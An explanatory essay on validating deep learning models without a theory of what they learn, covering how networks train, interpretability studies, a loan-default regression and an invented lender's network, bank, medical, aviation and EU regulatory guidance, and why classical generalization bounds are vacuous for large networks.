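# Validating deep learning models without an accepted theory of what they learn

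## The problem: approving a model that no theory explains

A deep learning model, or network, is a neural network with many layers, whose parameters are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Banks, hospitals and aircraft makers use such models, or want to, for important decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or whether a scan shows a tumour. Model validation is the independent work of showing that a model is fit for its stated purpose. It must be done before the model is used and continue during use.

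A deep learning model may predict very well, and a validator can measure how well, but nobody can derive from principles why it does so or say in full what it has learned. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic that a theory will emerge, but they concede that no unified scientific framework explains why or how networks learn their tasks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts deep learning with rockets and drugs, where engineers can base part of their confidence on physics and chemistry. Deep learning has advanced mostly through experiment and benchmark scores.

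### How a network learns

A network is a very long calculation that repeats one simple step. Its nodes sit in layers. Each node takes the numbers coming out of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer receives the raw data about a case, and the last layer gives the prediction, such as the probability that a borrower will default.

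Suppose one node in a loan model receives two facts, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether real estate backs the loan, and whether the economy is in recession. The weights are −2 and 1.5, and the bias is 0.3. For a loan without real estate, a recession raises the node's output from 0.3 to 1.8. For a loan with real estate, the total is negative either way, so the output is zero and the recession makes no difference. The rule that real estate cancels the effect of a recession results from the two weights and the bias, and no programmer wrote it.

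Training finds those numbers. The weights start at random values. The network makes predictions for a set of cases with known outcomes, the training data, and a formula scores the error. The one in *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which describes a method for explaining networks, is half the sum of the squared differences between predicted and true values. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows for each parameter how a small change would raise or lower the error, and the training program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

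new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the error

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times. Developers choose the learning rate, the number of layers and similar settings (the hyperparameters) before training starts.

A low error on the training data proves little, because a large enough network can memorise its examples. A model that does well on its training data but badly on new cases is overfitted. To detect this, developers keep some cases out of both training and the choice between candidate models. These cases are called held-out data, and measuring a model's performance on them is called a held-out test. A model generalises if it performs well on cases outside its training data.

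Simon and colleagues name four ingredients of any deep learning system (architecture, data, task and learning rule) and point out that a researcher can record every weight and gradient during training. They think these systems are hard to explain because the ingredients interact in ways too complicated to work out on paper, not because anything is hidden.

### Three things that "understanding the model" can mean

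When people say that nobody understands a model, they may mean that no general theory explains why the training procedure above produces networks that generalize. They may instead mean that nobody knows which patterns this particular network learned and how it combines them. Or they may mean that nobody can explain why it produced one output, such as the refusal of one applicant.

Knowing how a network is built and trained is not enough to explain how it works after training. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They teach that code to students, who understand it. Yet after training, the researchers can inspect all of the network's millions of weights and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

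Researchers can understand a trained network without a theory of training, and the best example is a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For a long stretch, it got the training pairs right and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

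The researchers then analyzed the network's weights. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the angles with standard trigonometric identities, and picks the answer c for which cos(w(a + b − c)) is largest, where w is a frequency. It does this at five frequencies at once. Removing those five reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. This is about as well as any network is understood, and the researchers got there without a general theory of training.

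An explanation of one network also transfers poorly to others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks share an algorithm at a more abstract level, but it recounts earlier experiments in which changing the hyperparameters led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Multiplication modulo a prime remained poorly characterised until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the difficulty to researchers' use of a mathematical transform suited to addition. The right transform revealed that the network reduces multiplication to addition.

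Engineers can also have a partial theory of training without knowing what a network has learned. Simon and colleagues describe a result on how training changes with a network's width, meaning the number of nodes in a layer. It lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, where it stays close to the best value. They add that the mathematics does not fully explain how well this works in practice. An engineer could train a loan model this way without knowing whether it relies on collateral or on postcodes.

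Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) note in *Model Validation Practice in Banking* that a ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions and computes an ordinary linear formula within each one. A bank that needs a reason for one applicant's score can therefore write down the exact formula that produced it. But an applicant with slightly different finances may fall into another region, with another formula, and neither formula shows why training produced it.

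The separation is imperfect. Someone who knew a network's whole algorithm, as Nanda and colleagues nearly do for theirs, would also know the reason for each of its answers. Partial knowledge doesn't provide those reasons. For example, a bank may establish that its model generally favours long loan terms and still not know why it turned down a particular applicant who asked for one.

### A loan model that a validator can defend line by line

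Older statistical models did not force these distinctions on anyone. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, is a good case because a validator can read the whole model. Li, Mickel and Taylor (2018), in *Should This Loan be Approved or Denied?*, built one for a statistics course from real loans that the US Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, had partly guaranteed. They took 2,102 loans to Californian real-estate and rental businesses, fitted the model on half and tested it on the other half. The model is one line long:

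log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × real estate + β₂ × guaranteed portion + β₃ × recession

P is the probability of default, and P / (1 − P) is the odds of default. The fitted coefficient for real estate is −2.1282. Raising e to that power gives 0.12, so the odds of default on a loan backed by property are 12% of the odds on one that isn't, if the other two inputs are equal.

Each term can be justified. Land is often worth enough to cover the outstanding debt, and in the SBA's national records of 899,164 loans, 1.64% of property-backed loans defaulted, compared with 21.16% of the others. Of the loans active during the 2007–2009 recession, 31.21% defaulted, compared with 16.63% of the rest. Borrowers who paid in full had, on average, a slightly larger share of their loan guaranteed. Li, Mickel and Taylor dropped the age of the business and the size of the loan because neither was statistically significant,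 and an SBA employee with more than 30 years' experience agreed that this made economic sense.

The model is just as easy to challenge, because a validator who doubts an assumption can see which variable depends on it. For example, the "real estate" variable indicates a loan term of 20 years or more. The three statisticians used this as a stand-in for real estate because only property-backed loans run that long.

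A model can be easy to defend and still not very accurate. This model misclassified 338 of the 1,051 loans in the test half (32.16%), and 324 of those defaulted after it rated them lower risk.

Deep networks are tempting because they can predict better than simpler models. *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016) treats logistic regression as a network with no hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and compares it with a five-layer network. Both forecast how many loans in a pool the borrowers would pay off early over the next twelve months. On data outside the training sample, the five-layer network came much closer to the true numbers. Early repayment is a different event from default, but a lender will conclude that a deep network would predict default better too.

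The extra layers rule out the line-by-line defence. In a network, the real estate input has a separate weight for each node in the first hidden layer. Those nodes feed the next layer, and, as with the single node above, the effect at each step can depend on all the other inputs. No single weight corresponds to −2.1282, and a validator could read every weight without finding one that means anything on its own.

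Lillicrap and Kording suspect that more effort may not produce a theory of what these models learn. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. A network that models something complicated takes most of its content from that thing, so there may be no short, accurate description of the network. They present this as a conjecture that could be wrong. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether small-business lending is more like Go or tic-tac-toe, but a bank can get some evidence by also fitting a simple model and comparing the errors.

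### Which part of validation the missing theory affects

Bank validators divide their work into three parts, which also appear in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in April 2026. Validators assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design, assumptions and data are well founded. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what happened. In ongoing monitoring, they check whether an approved model still performs as expected while customers, products and markets change.

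Outcomes analysis doesn't need a theory of deep learning. The validator counts how often the predictions were right, and that count is as valid for a neural network as for a regression. Monitoring mostly repeats this count, although a theory would help the validator guess in advance which changes will hurt performance.

The lack of a theory most affects the review of conceptual soundness, but a validator can still do part of that review. Sudjianto and Zhang include data quality, the choice of inputs and the tuning of hyperparameters under this heading, and a validator can examine all of these for a network, for example by checking the data for missing incomes and impossible credit scores. The validator can also retrain the model from different random starting values and see whether the results hold. But the validator cannot work out the network's behaviour from its design. The loan regression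 rests on a stated, testable assumption that each input shifts the log odds by a fixed amount whatever the other inputs are. Li, Mickel and Taylor tested this assumption and found that it failed, because the effect of the guaranteed portion depended on both real estate and recession. They left this complication out because their students were beginners. A network has no comparable assumption that a validator could test and find false. The US regulators allow for this, and suggest that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical for some models than a review of their theoretical construction.

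Conceptual soundness still matters after extensive outcomes analysis, because a model can predict accurately for different reasons. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), accurate prediction may come from a causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of the training data, and a test on similar data may not distinguish between them. A lender can accept an unexplained correlation while it remains stable, but an accidental pattern may disappear in the next recession or when the application form changes.

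### An invented lender

Suppose a lender wants to use a neural network to approve small-business loans. The lender and its figures are invented, but its 20% default rate is close to the SBA's.

The network has one million 32-bit parameters, which take up four megabytes. It trained on 200,000 past loans, of which 40,000 (20%) ended in default. The lender set aside another 20,000 loans, chosen at random from the same records, and kept them out of training and model selection. The network incorrectly predicted default or repayment for 2,400 of these, an error rate of 12%. Predicting repayment every time would have produced about 4,000 errors.

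The network has five parameters for every loan it trained on. Li, Mickel and Taylor's regression had four parameters, including the constant, and more than 260 loans for each parameter.

Like the SBA's records, these contain only approved loans, which would be a problem for any model. Li, Mickel and Taylor warn that the default rate in such data is probably lower than it would be among all applicants, because the applications that looked worst were rejected. The 12% therefore describes only approved borrowers, but the network will be used to assess everyone who applies.

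The lender's developers can give the validator the training code, the loan records, all one million parameters and the 12% figure. They got the 12% by counting, and no accepted theory would have let them derive it from the code and the training loans.

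## What regulators ask a validator to show

Regulators are unlikely to reject the invented lender's network just because no theory explains its measured error rate. US bank supervisors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the EU's lawmakers have all written rules or guidance that cover such models, and none of them requires a general theory of why deep learning works. They differ on how well the people using a model must understand it, and on what evidence can substitute for that understanding. US bank supervisors came closest to asking for a theory, in guidance they withdrew in April 2026.

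### US banks from 2011 to April 2026

For fifteen years, validators at US banks worked from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into estimates. They wanted developers to document a model's design, theory and logic, and generally to support them with published research and sound industry practice. The data had to be consistent with the theory behind the approach, and validators were supposed to compare the model with alternative theories.

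A strict validator could have used those sentences to reject any neural network, while a lenient one could have replied that research can support a method without explaining it. The lender's developers could cite *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk*, in which a five-layer network forecast early repayments better than logistic regression did. That result is evidence that such networks work on loan data, though it doesn't provide a theory of how they learn. The lenient reading seems closer to what the agencies meant, since they also accepted industry practice as support, and a practice can be sound even if no one has a theory of it.

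Much of the 2011 guidance concerned testing, and most of the tests can be used on a neural network. In sensitivity analysis, a validator changes an input slightly and checks that the output moves by a reasonable amount. Suppose an applicant asks for 1% more money. It would be reasonable for the lender's network to raise its estimate of the chance of default from 8% to 8.1%, but a jump to 30% would suggest that the model is unstable around that applicant. The agencies told managers who find such instability to consider changing the model, relying on it less, restricting its use or building another. They also recommended changing several inputs together, which can expose unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values to find out where the model stops working. A validator needs a working copy of the model and some idea of what a reasonable answer would be to run these tests.

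The lender would have had more trouble with back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. The agencies called held-out samples important but said they were no substitute for a back-test. The lender picked its 20,000 held-out loans at random from the same records as the training loans, so its 12% error rate comes from the same years and economy. For a back-test, it would have to train on loans made before some date and test on later ones. Business loans can take years to go bad, and for forecasts that take this long to check, the agencies suggested adding early-warning measures that start soon after a model goes into use. The lender could, for example, count payments missed in the first six months.

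The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), advised banks that could not use a key validation tool to tell senior management and to compensate, for example by adjusting the outputs, restricting the model's use or relying on other models. The letter's examples were missing data and unobservable prices. A bank could read the advice broadly enough to cover the lack of a theory of what a model learns. But the letter also called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates. The lender could document fully how it trained its network but could say very little about what the million parameters do together.

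### The replacement of April 2026

In letter SR 26-2, dated 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text. The agencies still divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but they dropped the sentence about published research. Validators are to judge a model's reliability from its assumptions, methods, data and "relevant theories, as appropriate", and they may use other assessments in place of a review of theoretical construction.

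The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies also loosened the timetable. In 2011 they wanted banks to review every model at least once a year. The 2026 guidance sets no interval, and the frequency depends on the model's purpose, its method, how often it changes and the limits of the data. Validation should still generally come before first use. The 2011 guidance allowed exceptions where validation was not feasible, for instance because data were scarce. The 2026 guidance gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model before validating it. A bank that does so should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as a cap on its use or closer monitoring. This is a substantial concession for a network whose behaviour nobody can derive from its design, because the bank has to learn most of what it can about such a network through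 testing.

The guidance is also more fully voluntary than before. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. An examiner who objects to the lender's validation file would therefore have to argue that the lender is running its business unsafely, which is harder than arguing that it skipped a step. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but say it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models.

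Most smaller banks also answer to state supervisors. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI.

One deletion that matters for neural networks has drawn little attention. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also rescinded a 2021 booklet of the same name from the OCC's handbook for examiners, along with 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The booklet was where the OCC had explicitly addressed AI. When a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the booklet told banks to decide whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. The April guidance has no equivalent instruction and describes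 interpretability measures only as something a bank may find practical.

### Whether a neural network counts as a model

The agencies also changed their definition of a model in 2026. A model is now a "complex" quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into estimates. The new definition drops mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions. It excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

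A bank could use those words to argue that the guidance doesn't cover its network. Its developers applied a technique, gradient descent, to loan records. They didn't use economic theory to specify that property lowers the risk of default. A trained network of this kind is also deterministic, so the same application always gets the same score.

The argument has some merit, but it fails. Choosing parameters to minimise the sum of squared errors is the method of least squares, which has had a statistical justification for two centuries. Treating the output as a probability of default is also a statistical claim, and the validator can check it by counting how many borrowers with a score of 10% default. The network is deterministic once training ends, but its rules come from estimation. In a footnote to the guidance, the agencies say that their principles apply to "non-generative, non-agentic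 AI models", which removes most of the remaining doubt.

A theory of how to estimate parameters from data is enough to satisfy the word "theories" in the definition, and deep learning has always had one. The definition doesn't require a theory of what a network learns and why it generalises, which is the theory deep learning lacks.

The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, saying that both are new and changing quickly. If the lender used a language model to read the accounts that applicants submit and passed the results to its network, SR 26-2 would cover the network but not the language model, even though one mistake could affect both. For anything outside the guidance, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls.

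### What conceptual soundness can mean for a network

The agencies kept the phrase "conceptual soundness" and gave validators more freedom over how to establish it. For the lender, benchmarking is probably the most useful substitute for theory. Suppose the validator fits a logistic regression to the same 200,000 loans, and it gets 3,000 of the 20,000 held-out cases wrong, while the network gets 2,400 wrong. (The lender and the figures are invented.) The bank would then make 600 fewer errors on those cases by using the network, but it can't interpret that model.

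The validator can then pull the files on which the two models disagree. If the network does better mainly on loans that involve both property and a recession, that is reassuring, because Li, Mickel and Taylor also found interactions that their formula left out. If it does better mainly on loans from one branch, the validator should ask what is odd about that branch's records. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC warned that matching a benchmark is some evidence in a model's favour but should not give the bank false comfort. A model and its benchmark can easily agree if both were trained on the same flawed records.

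Data selection is another part of conceptual soundness that a validator can assess without a theory of what the model learns. The 2011 guidance was more specific about it than its replacement, calling on developers to show that data were suitable and reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio, to track any gaps, and to identify and justify every proxy. The lender would have had to document that its records contain only approved loans, whereas the network will score every applicant. It would also have had to justify any use of a 20-year term as a proxy for real estate. A validator can still ask for both under the 2026 text, which covers data selection and input quality.

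Both versions use the term "effective challenge", by which the agencies mean critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's weaknesses, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A challenger can dispute a single coefficient in a regression but has to dispute the behaviour of the lender's network, for instance by asking why a higher income raises the predicted risk for a particular group of applicants. The developers may be able to say only that the network learned this from the training data. The agencies leave the bank to decide whether that is acceptable, which depends on how many applicants it affects and how badly.

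### The OCC's framework for riskier uses

In April the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance, SR 26-2, but promised a request for information on banks' use of AI that would include both. On 4 November 2026 the OCC announced, in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence, and the framework covers existing systems. The OCC lists credit decisions among the uses it has in mind, but in a footnote it describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI and leaves other models to the April guidance. The lender's network therefore stays under SR 26-2.

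In the April guidance, a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, and its overall risk also depends on its purpose and how much business depends on it. In November the OCC suggested that banks might classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency it has and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start payments, which could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

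On that view, a network's risk depends on what happens when it is wrong and whether anyone can step in, so being unexplained does not by itself make it high-risk. This is sensible up to a point, because it directs effort to the systems that can do damage, but it doesn't help much with the lender's problem. Credit decisions are consequential, and the validator has to know how the network behaves to estimate how often it will be wrong, and for whom.

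Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, lists explainability among the factors a bank may weigh when it classifies a use, along with reversibility, financial impact and data sensitivity. The firm also reports the OCC's warning that opaque systems may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to suit systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

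### The argument for accepting weaker explanations

International supervisors had been debating the same trade-off. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), an occasional paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the since-withdrawn 2011 US guidance. Only a couple of the documents mentioned explainability by name, but the paper found it implied in nearly all the others. They expected boards to understand the models they oversee, documentation to set out theory, assumptions and logic, and validators to assess conceptual soundness.

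Deep networks would probably struggle to comply with regulators' requirements, because nobody can conclusively trace an output to a combination of inputs. Regulators also give a high risk rating to models that are complex and hard to explain, and that rating brings more intensive requirements, including the ones these models are least able to meet.

The national rules differ most clearly over models that a bank buys from a vendor. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to treat any third-party model they do not fully understand as unfit for purpose. Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available. The 2011 US guidance allowed a bank that could not see inside a vendor's model to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The Emirati rule is the strictest, and a bank that applied it literally could buy hardly any deep learning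 models, because the vendors do not fully understand them either. Even that rule requires a bank to understand only the model in question, which it could do without a general theory of training.

Explanation methods only partly fill the gap. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that, among other weaknesses, an explanation can misdescribe the model, change drastically after a small change to the input, or sound plausible but mislead. There is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.

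They propose that a bank should justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by showing how much better it performs than challenger models in scenarios with substantially different inputs. They go further and suggest that supervisors could allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones. This would apply only to models whose shortfall is small, and the safeguards would include frequent stability tests (some by third parties), close monitoring of outputs, stronger data governance and human oversight. Automatic "circuit breakers" would halt the model in extreme conditions. For the most important uses, the bank should be ready to stop using the model quickly once it finds a relevant flaw.

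The case for the proposal is that a ban does harm too. If a network identifies bad loans better, a bank that must use a weaker model will lend to more people who can't repay and refuse more who can. Requiring intuitive estimates can also rule out better ones. Under the rules for banks' capital models, estimates should be "plausible and intuitive", but the paper cites an observation by the Dutch central bank and markets authority that AI can produce an unintuitive result that turns out to be the better estimate.

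The weak point is the condition that the explainability shortfall be small. Without an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, nobody can measure the shortfall, and "small" will mean whatever a particular supervisor is willing to accept. The condition on performance is easier to check, so supervisors will probably rely on it more in practice. But accidental patterns in past data can still make a network look better than it is, and testing on substantially different inputs will catch them only if the testers think of the right differences. The paper also cites a Canadian report's view that complex models do not always predict better. When they don't, the bank has no performance gain to offset the loss of explainability.

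The US agencies took a partly similar approach seven months later. They let banks replace a review of theory with other assessments but did not ask for better performance in return.

#### Capital models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat models that determine a bank's regulatory capital as a harder case. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Supervisors let some banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and a bank that reports less risk needs less capital. A model that underestimates risk therefore also reduces the capital available to absorb the resulting losses. When supervisors on the Basel Committee first considered allowing such models for credit risk, in 2001, they warned that a "black box" that bank staff did not understand well gave no confidence in its ratings. Some banks, including Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, have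 nevertheless used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

Supervisors could forbid complex AI models here, but banks would have less reason to develop models that might improve their risk management. As a compromise, the four researchers suggest allowing them only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or tightening the "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose the supervisors' standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion and the bank's models put them at $60 billion. Under the Basel III floor of 72.5%, the bank must use $72.5 billion. If supervisors set a floor of 90% for networks, it would have to use $90 billion, and would keep only a quarter of the reduction from its own models. Such a floor limits the damage from misunderstanding a network without requiring anyone to understand it.

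#### The insurance supervisors' options

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise the responses that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors set out in July 2025. An insurer could use only simple, explainable systems, keep a complex model in the background to challenge and refine the traditional one that sets prices, or deploy the complex model with explanation tools while recognising their limitations. It should consider a simpler model where the stakes are high or the tools are inadequate. Where it can't reach the explainability it wants, it should add and document other protections, such as guardrails and human oversight. A system that is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

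Using the complex model as a challenger to the traditional one deserves more attention than it gets. An insurer or lender that did this would learn where its traditional model goes wrong without having to defend the complex model to anyone, but its decisions would be somewhat less accurate than if the complex model made them.

### Medical devices

The FDA judges devices mainly by evidence of what they do to patients. Under US regulations, the manufacturer of a high-risk device must provide "valid scientific evidence" that gives reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective. This evidence ranges from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories by qualified experts. A device is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is for, and safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The manufacturer of a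 lower-risk device can often show instead that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and neither route requires a theory of why a network generalises.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that uses neural networks to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without needing a specialist to interpret them. The agency relied on a study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of those who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not.

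The study tested the software on people similar to the patients doctors would use it on, in the same kind of clinic. The lender's 12% lacks that support because the lender measured it only on approved borrowers. To get evidence like the FDA's, a lender would have to run the network on new applicants and wait for the outcomes. It would also have to lend to some people it would normally refuse, to learn whether they would repay.

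### Aircraft

Aviation engineers traditionally gain confidence in software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and then to a test. This isn't possible for a neural network, because no particular weight implements "recognise the runway". EASA responded by developing learning assurance in a series of concept papers. The aim of learning assurance is to show that the applicant has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model generalises and is robust enough for its job.

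The applicant first defines the operating domain, such as the runways, altitudes, weather and light for a landing aid. It then shows that its data are accurate and cover that domain, and records how it designed and trained the model. It verifies the trained model on separate data, converts it into the form that will run on the aircraft, and verifies it again because the conversion can change its behaviour. Finally, it tests the complete system against the original requirements. EASA also expects explanations suited to the people who use and investigate the system, and has studied mathematical bounds on error.

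In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would turn its work on trustworthy AI into formal specifications and guidance for applicants. The proposal puts much more weight than the FDA does on how the developers built the model. That makes sense for a part whose failures must be extremely rare. A study with 900 patients can estimate an error rate of around 10%, but no affordable number of test flights could confirm a rate of one in a hundred million. A well-documented process can't confirm that rate either, but it rules out some of the ways the model could be wrong. The rest of the aircraft has to tolerate the remaining errors.

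### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies across these sectors. It places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. The lender's network would probably count as high-risk if it scored sole traders in the EU, but might not if it scored only companies.

Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep technical documentation and logs, arrange for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The documentation must cover the system's general logic and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. The system must also be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and some affected people have a separate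 right to an explanation. None of these duties requires a theory of learning, though the lender could still find the interpretation duty hard to meet.

Under the 2024 text, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in those products.

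### The evidence each regulator asks for

| Field | Main evidence | What users or validators must understand |
|---|---|---|
| US banks, 2011 to April 2026 | Documented design and theory, sensitivity tests, benchmarking, back-tests | How the model operates, its assumptions and limits |
| US banks since April 2026 (not enforceable) | Developmental evidence, comparison with outcomes, monitoring | Its limits; theory only where appropriate |
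| Generative and agentic AI in US national banks (not enforceable) | Controls and testing in proportion to the consequences of failure | Explainability is one factor among many |
| Insurance (international options) | Meaningful explanations, or simpler models, or added safeguards | Enough to explain outcomes to those affected |
| US medical devices | Clinical or other scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing device | Intended use, directions and warnings |
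| European aviation | A documented learning process, data that cover the operating domain, repeated verification | Explanations suited to crew and investigators |
| EU high-risk AI | Risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and robustness | Enough to interpret the output and oversee the system |

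## Why classical learning theory gives no useful guarantee for deep networks

Statistical learning theory, which studies when learning from examples works, has for decades offered theorems called generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. The theorems are correct, but the standard one is useless for a network as large as the lender's. The developers know how often the network is wrong on the 200,000 loans it learned from. A useful bound would limit how much worse it could do on new loans. The lender's validator could then put that limit in the file, and an examiner could check the proof.

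### The bound for a finite set of models

Take a single model that somebody fixed before seeing any data. Call its true error rate R, meaning the share of all possible cases it gets wrong, and call its error rate on a sample of n cases R̂. If the n cases come independently from the same source as future cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample makes the model look better than it is by t or more:

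P(R − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

With 1,000 cases, the chance of understating the error by five percentage points or more is at most e^(−5), or 0.7%.

Training breaks one of the assumptions because it selects a model based on how well it does on these particular cases. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, the chance that somebody gets ten heads is better than even, and that result wouldn't mean the person's coin is special.

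The classical remedy is to cover every model that training could have picked. Let H be the set of those models and |H| the number of them. The chance that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so:

P(some model in H has R − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ |H| × e^(−2nt²)

Now let δ be the risk of being wrong that the validator will tolerate, say 0.05. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, taking natural logarithms (ln) and solving for t gives:

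t = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every model in H, including the one chosen by training, is at most its training error plus t. The term t grows with the number of models in H and shrinks as the amount of data grows.

The lender's network has one million parameters of 32 bits each, or 32 million bits, so there are at most 2^32,000,000 different networks of this design. The logarithm of that number is 32,000,000 × 0.693, or about 22.18 million. The other term, ln(1/0.05), is about 3, which is too small to matter. With 200,000 loans, 2n is 400,000:

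t ≈ √(22,180,000 / 400,000) ≈ 7.4

The theorem guarantees that the network's true error is no more than its training error plus 740 percentage points. Researchers call a bound like this vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. The lender would need about 11 million loans to bring the bound on the gap below 100 points, and 4.4 billion to bring it down to five.

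The same theorem gives a useful guarantee for a small model. A regression with four 32-bit coefficients has only 128 bits, so with 200,000 loans the theorem limits the gap to about 1.5 points. For a single model fixed in advance, the limit would be 0.3 points, which is why cases held out of training give a much tighter guarantee.

Theorists have better ways to measure a set of models than counting its members. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in the set can label in every possible way, but it gives the lender no useful guarantee either. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n cases with d inputs. For 200,000 loans with 30 inputs each, that is 400,030 weights. A network less than half the size of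 the lender's could therefore reproduce any pattern of defaults, even a random one.

### Networks that memorise random labels

That proof concerns what a network could represent, but ordinary training might never find such a solution. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has over a million in 1,000 classes. They replaced the training labels with random ones, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and trained the same networks with the same settings. Because the labels had nothing to do with the pictures, no network could beat chance on new pictures.

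These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, without any of the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting:

| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | True | 0% | 14.25% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | Random | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | True | 0% | 23.93% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | Random | 0.18% | 90.14% |
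| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | True | 0% | 47.61% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | Random | 0% | 89.52% |

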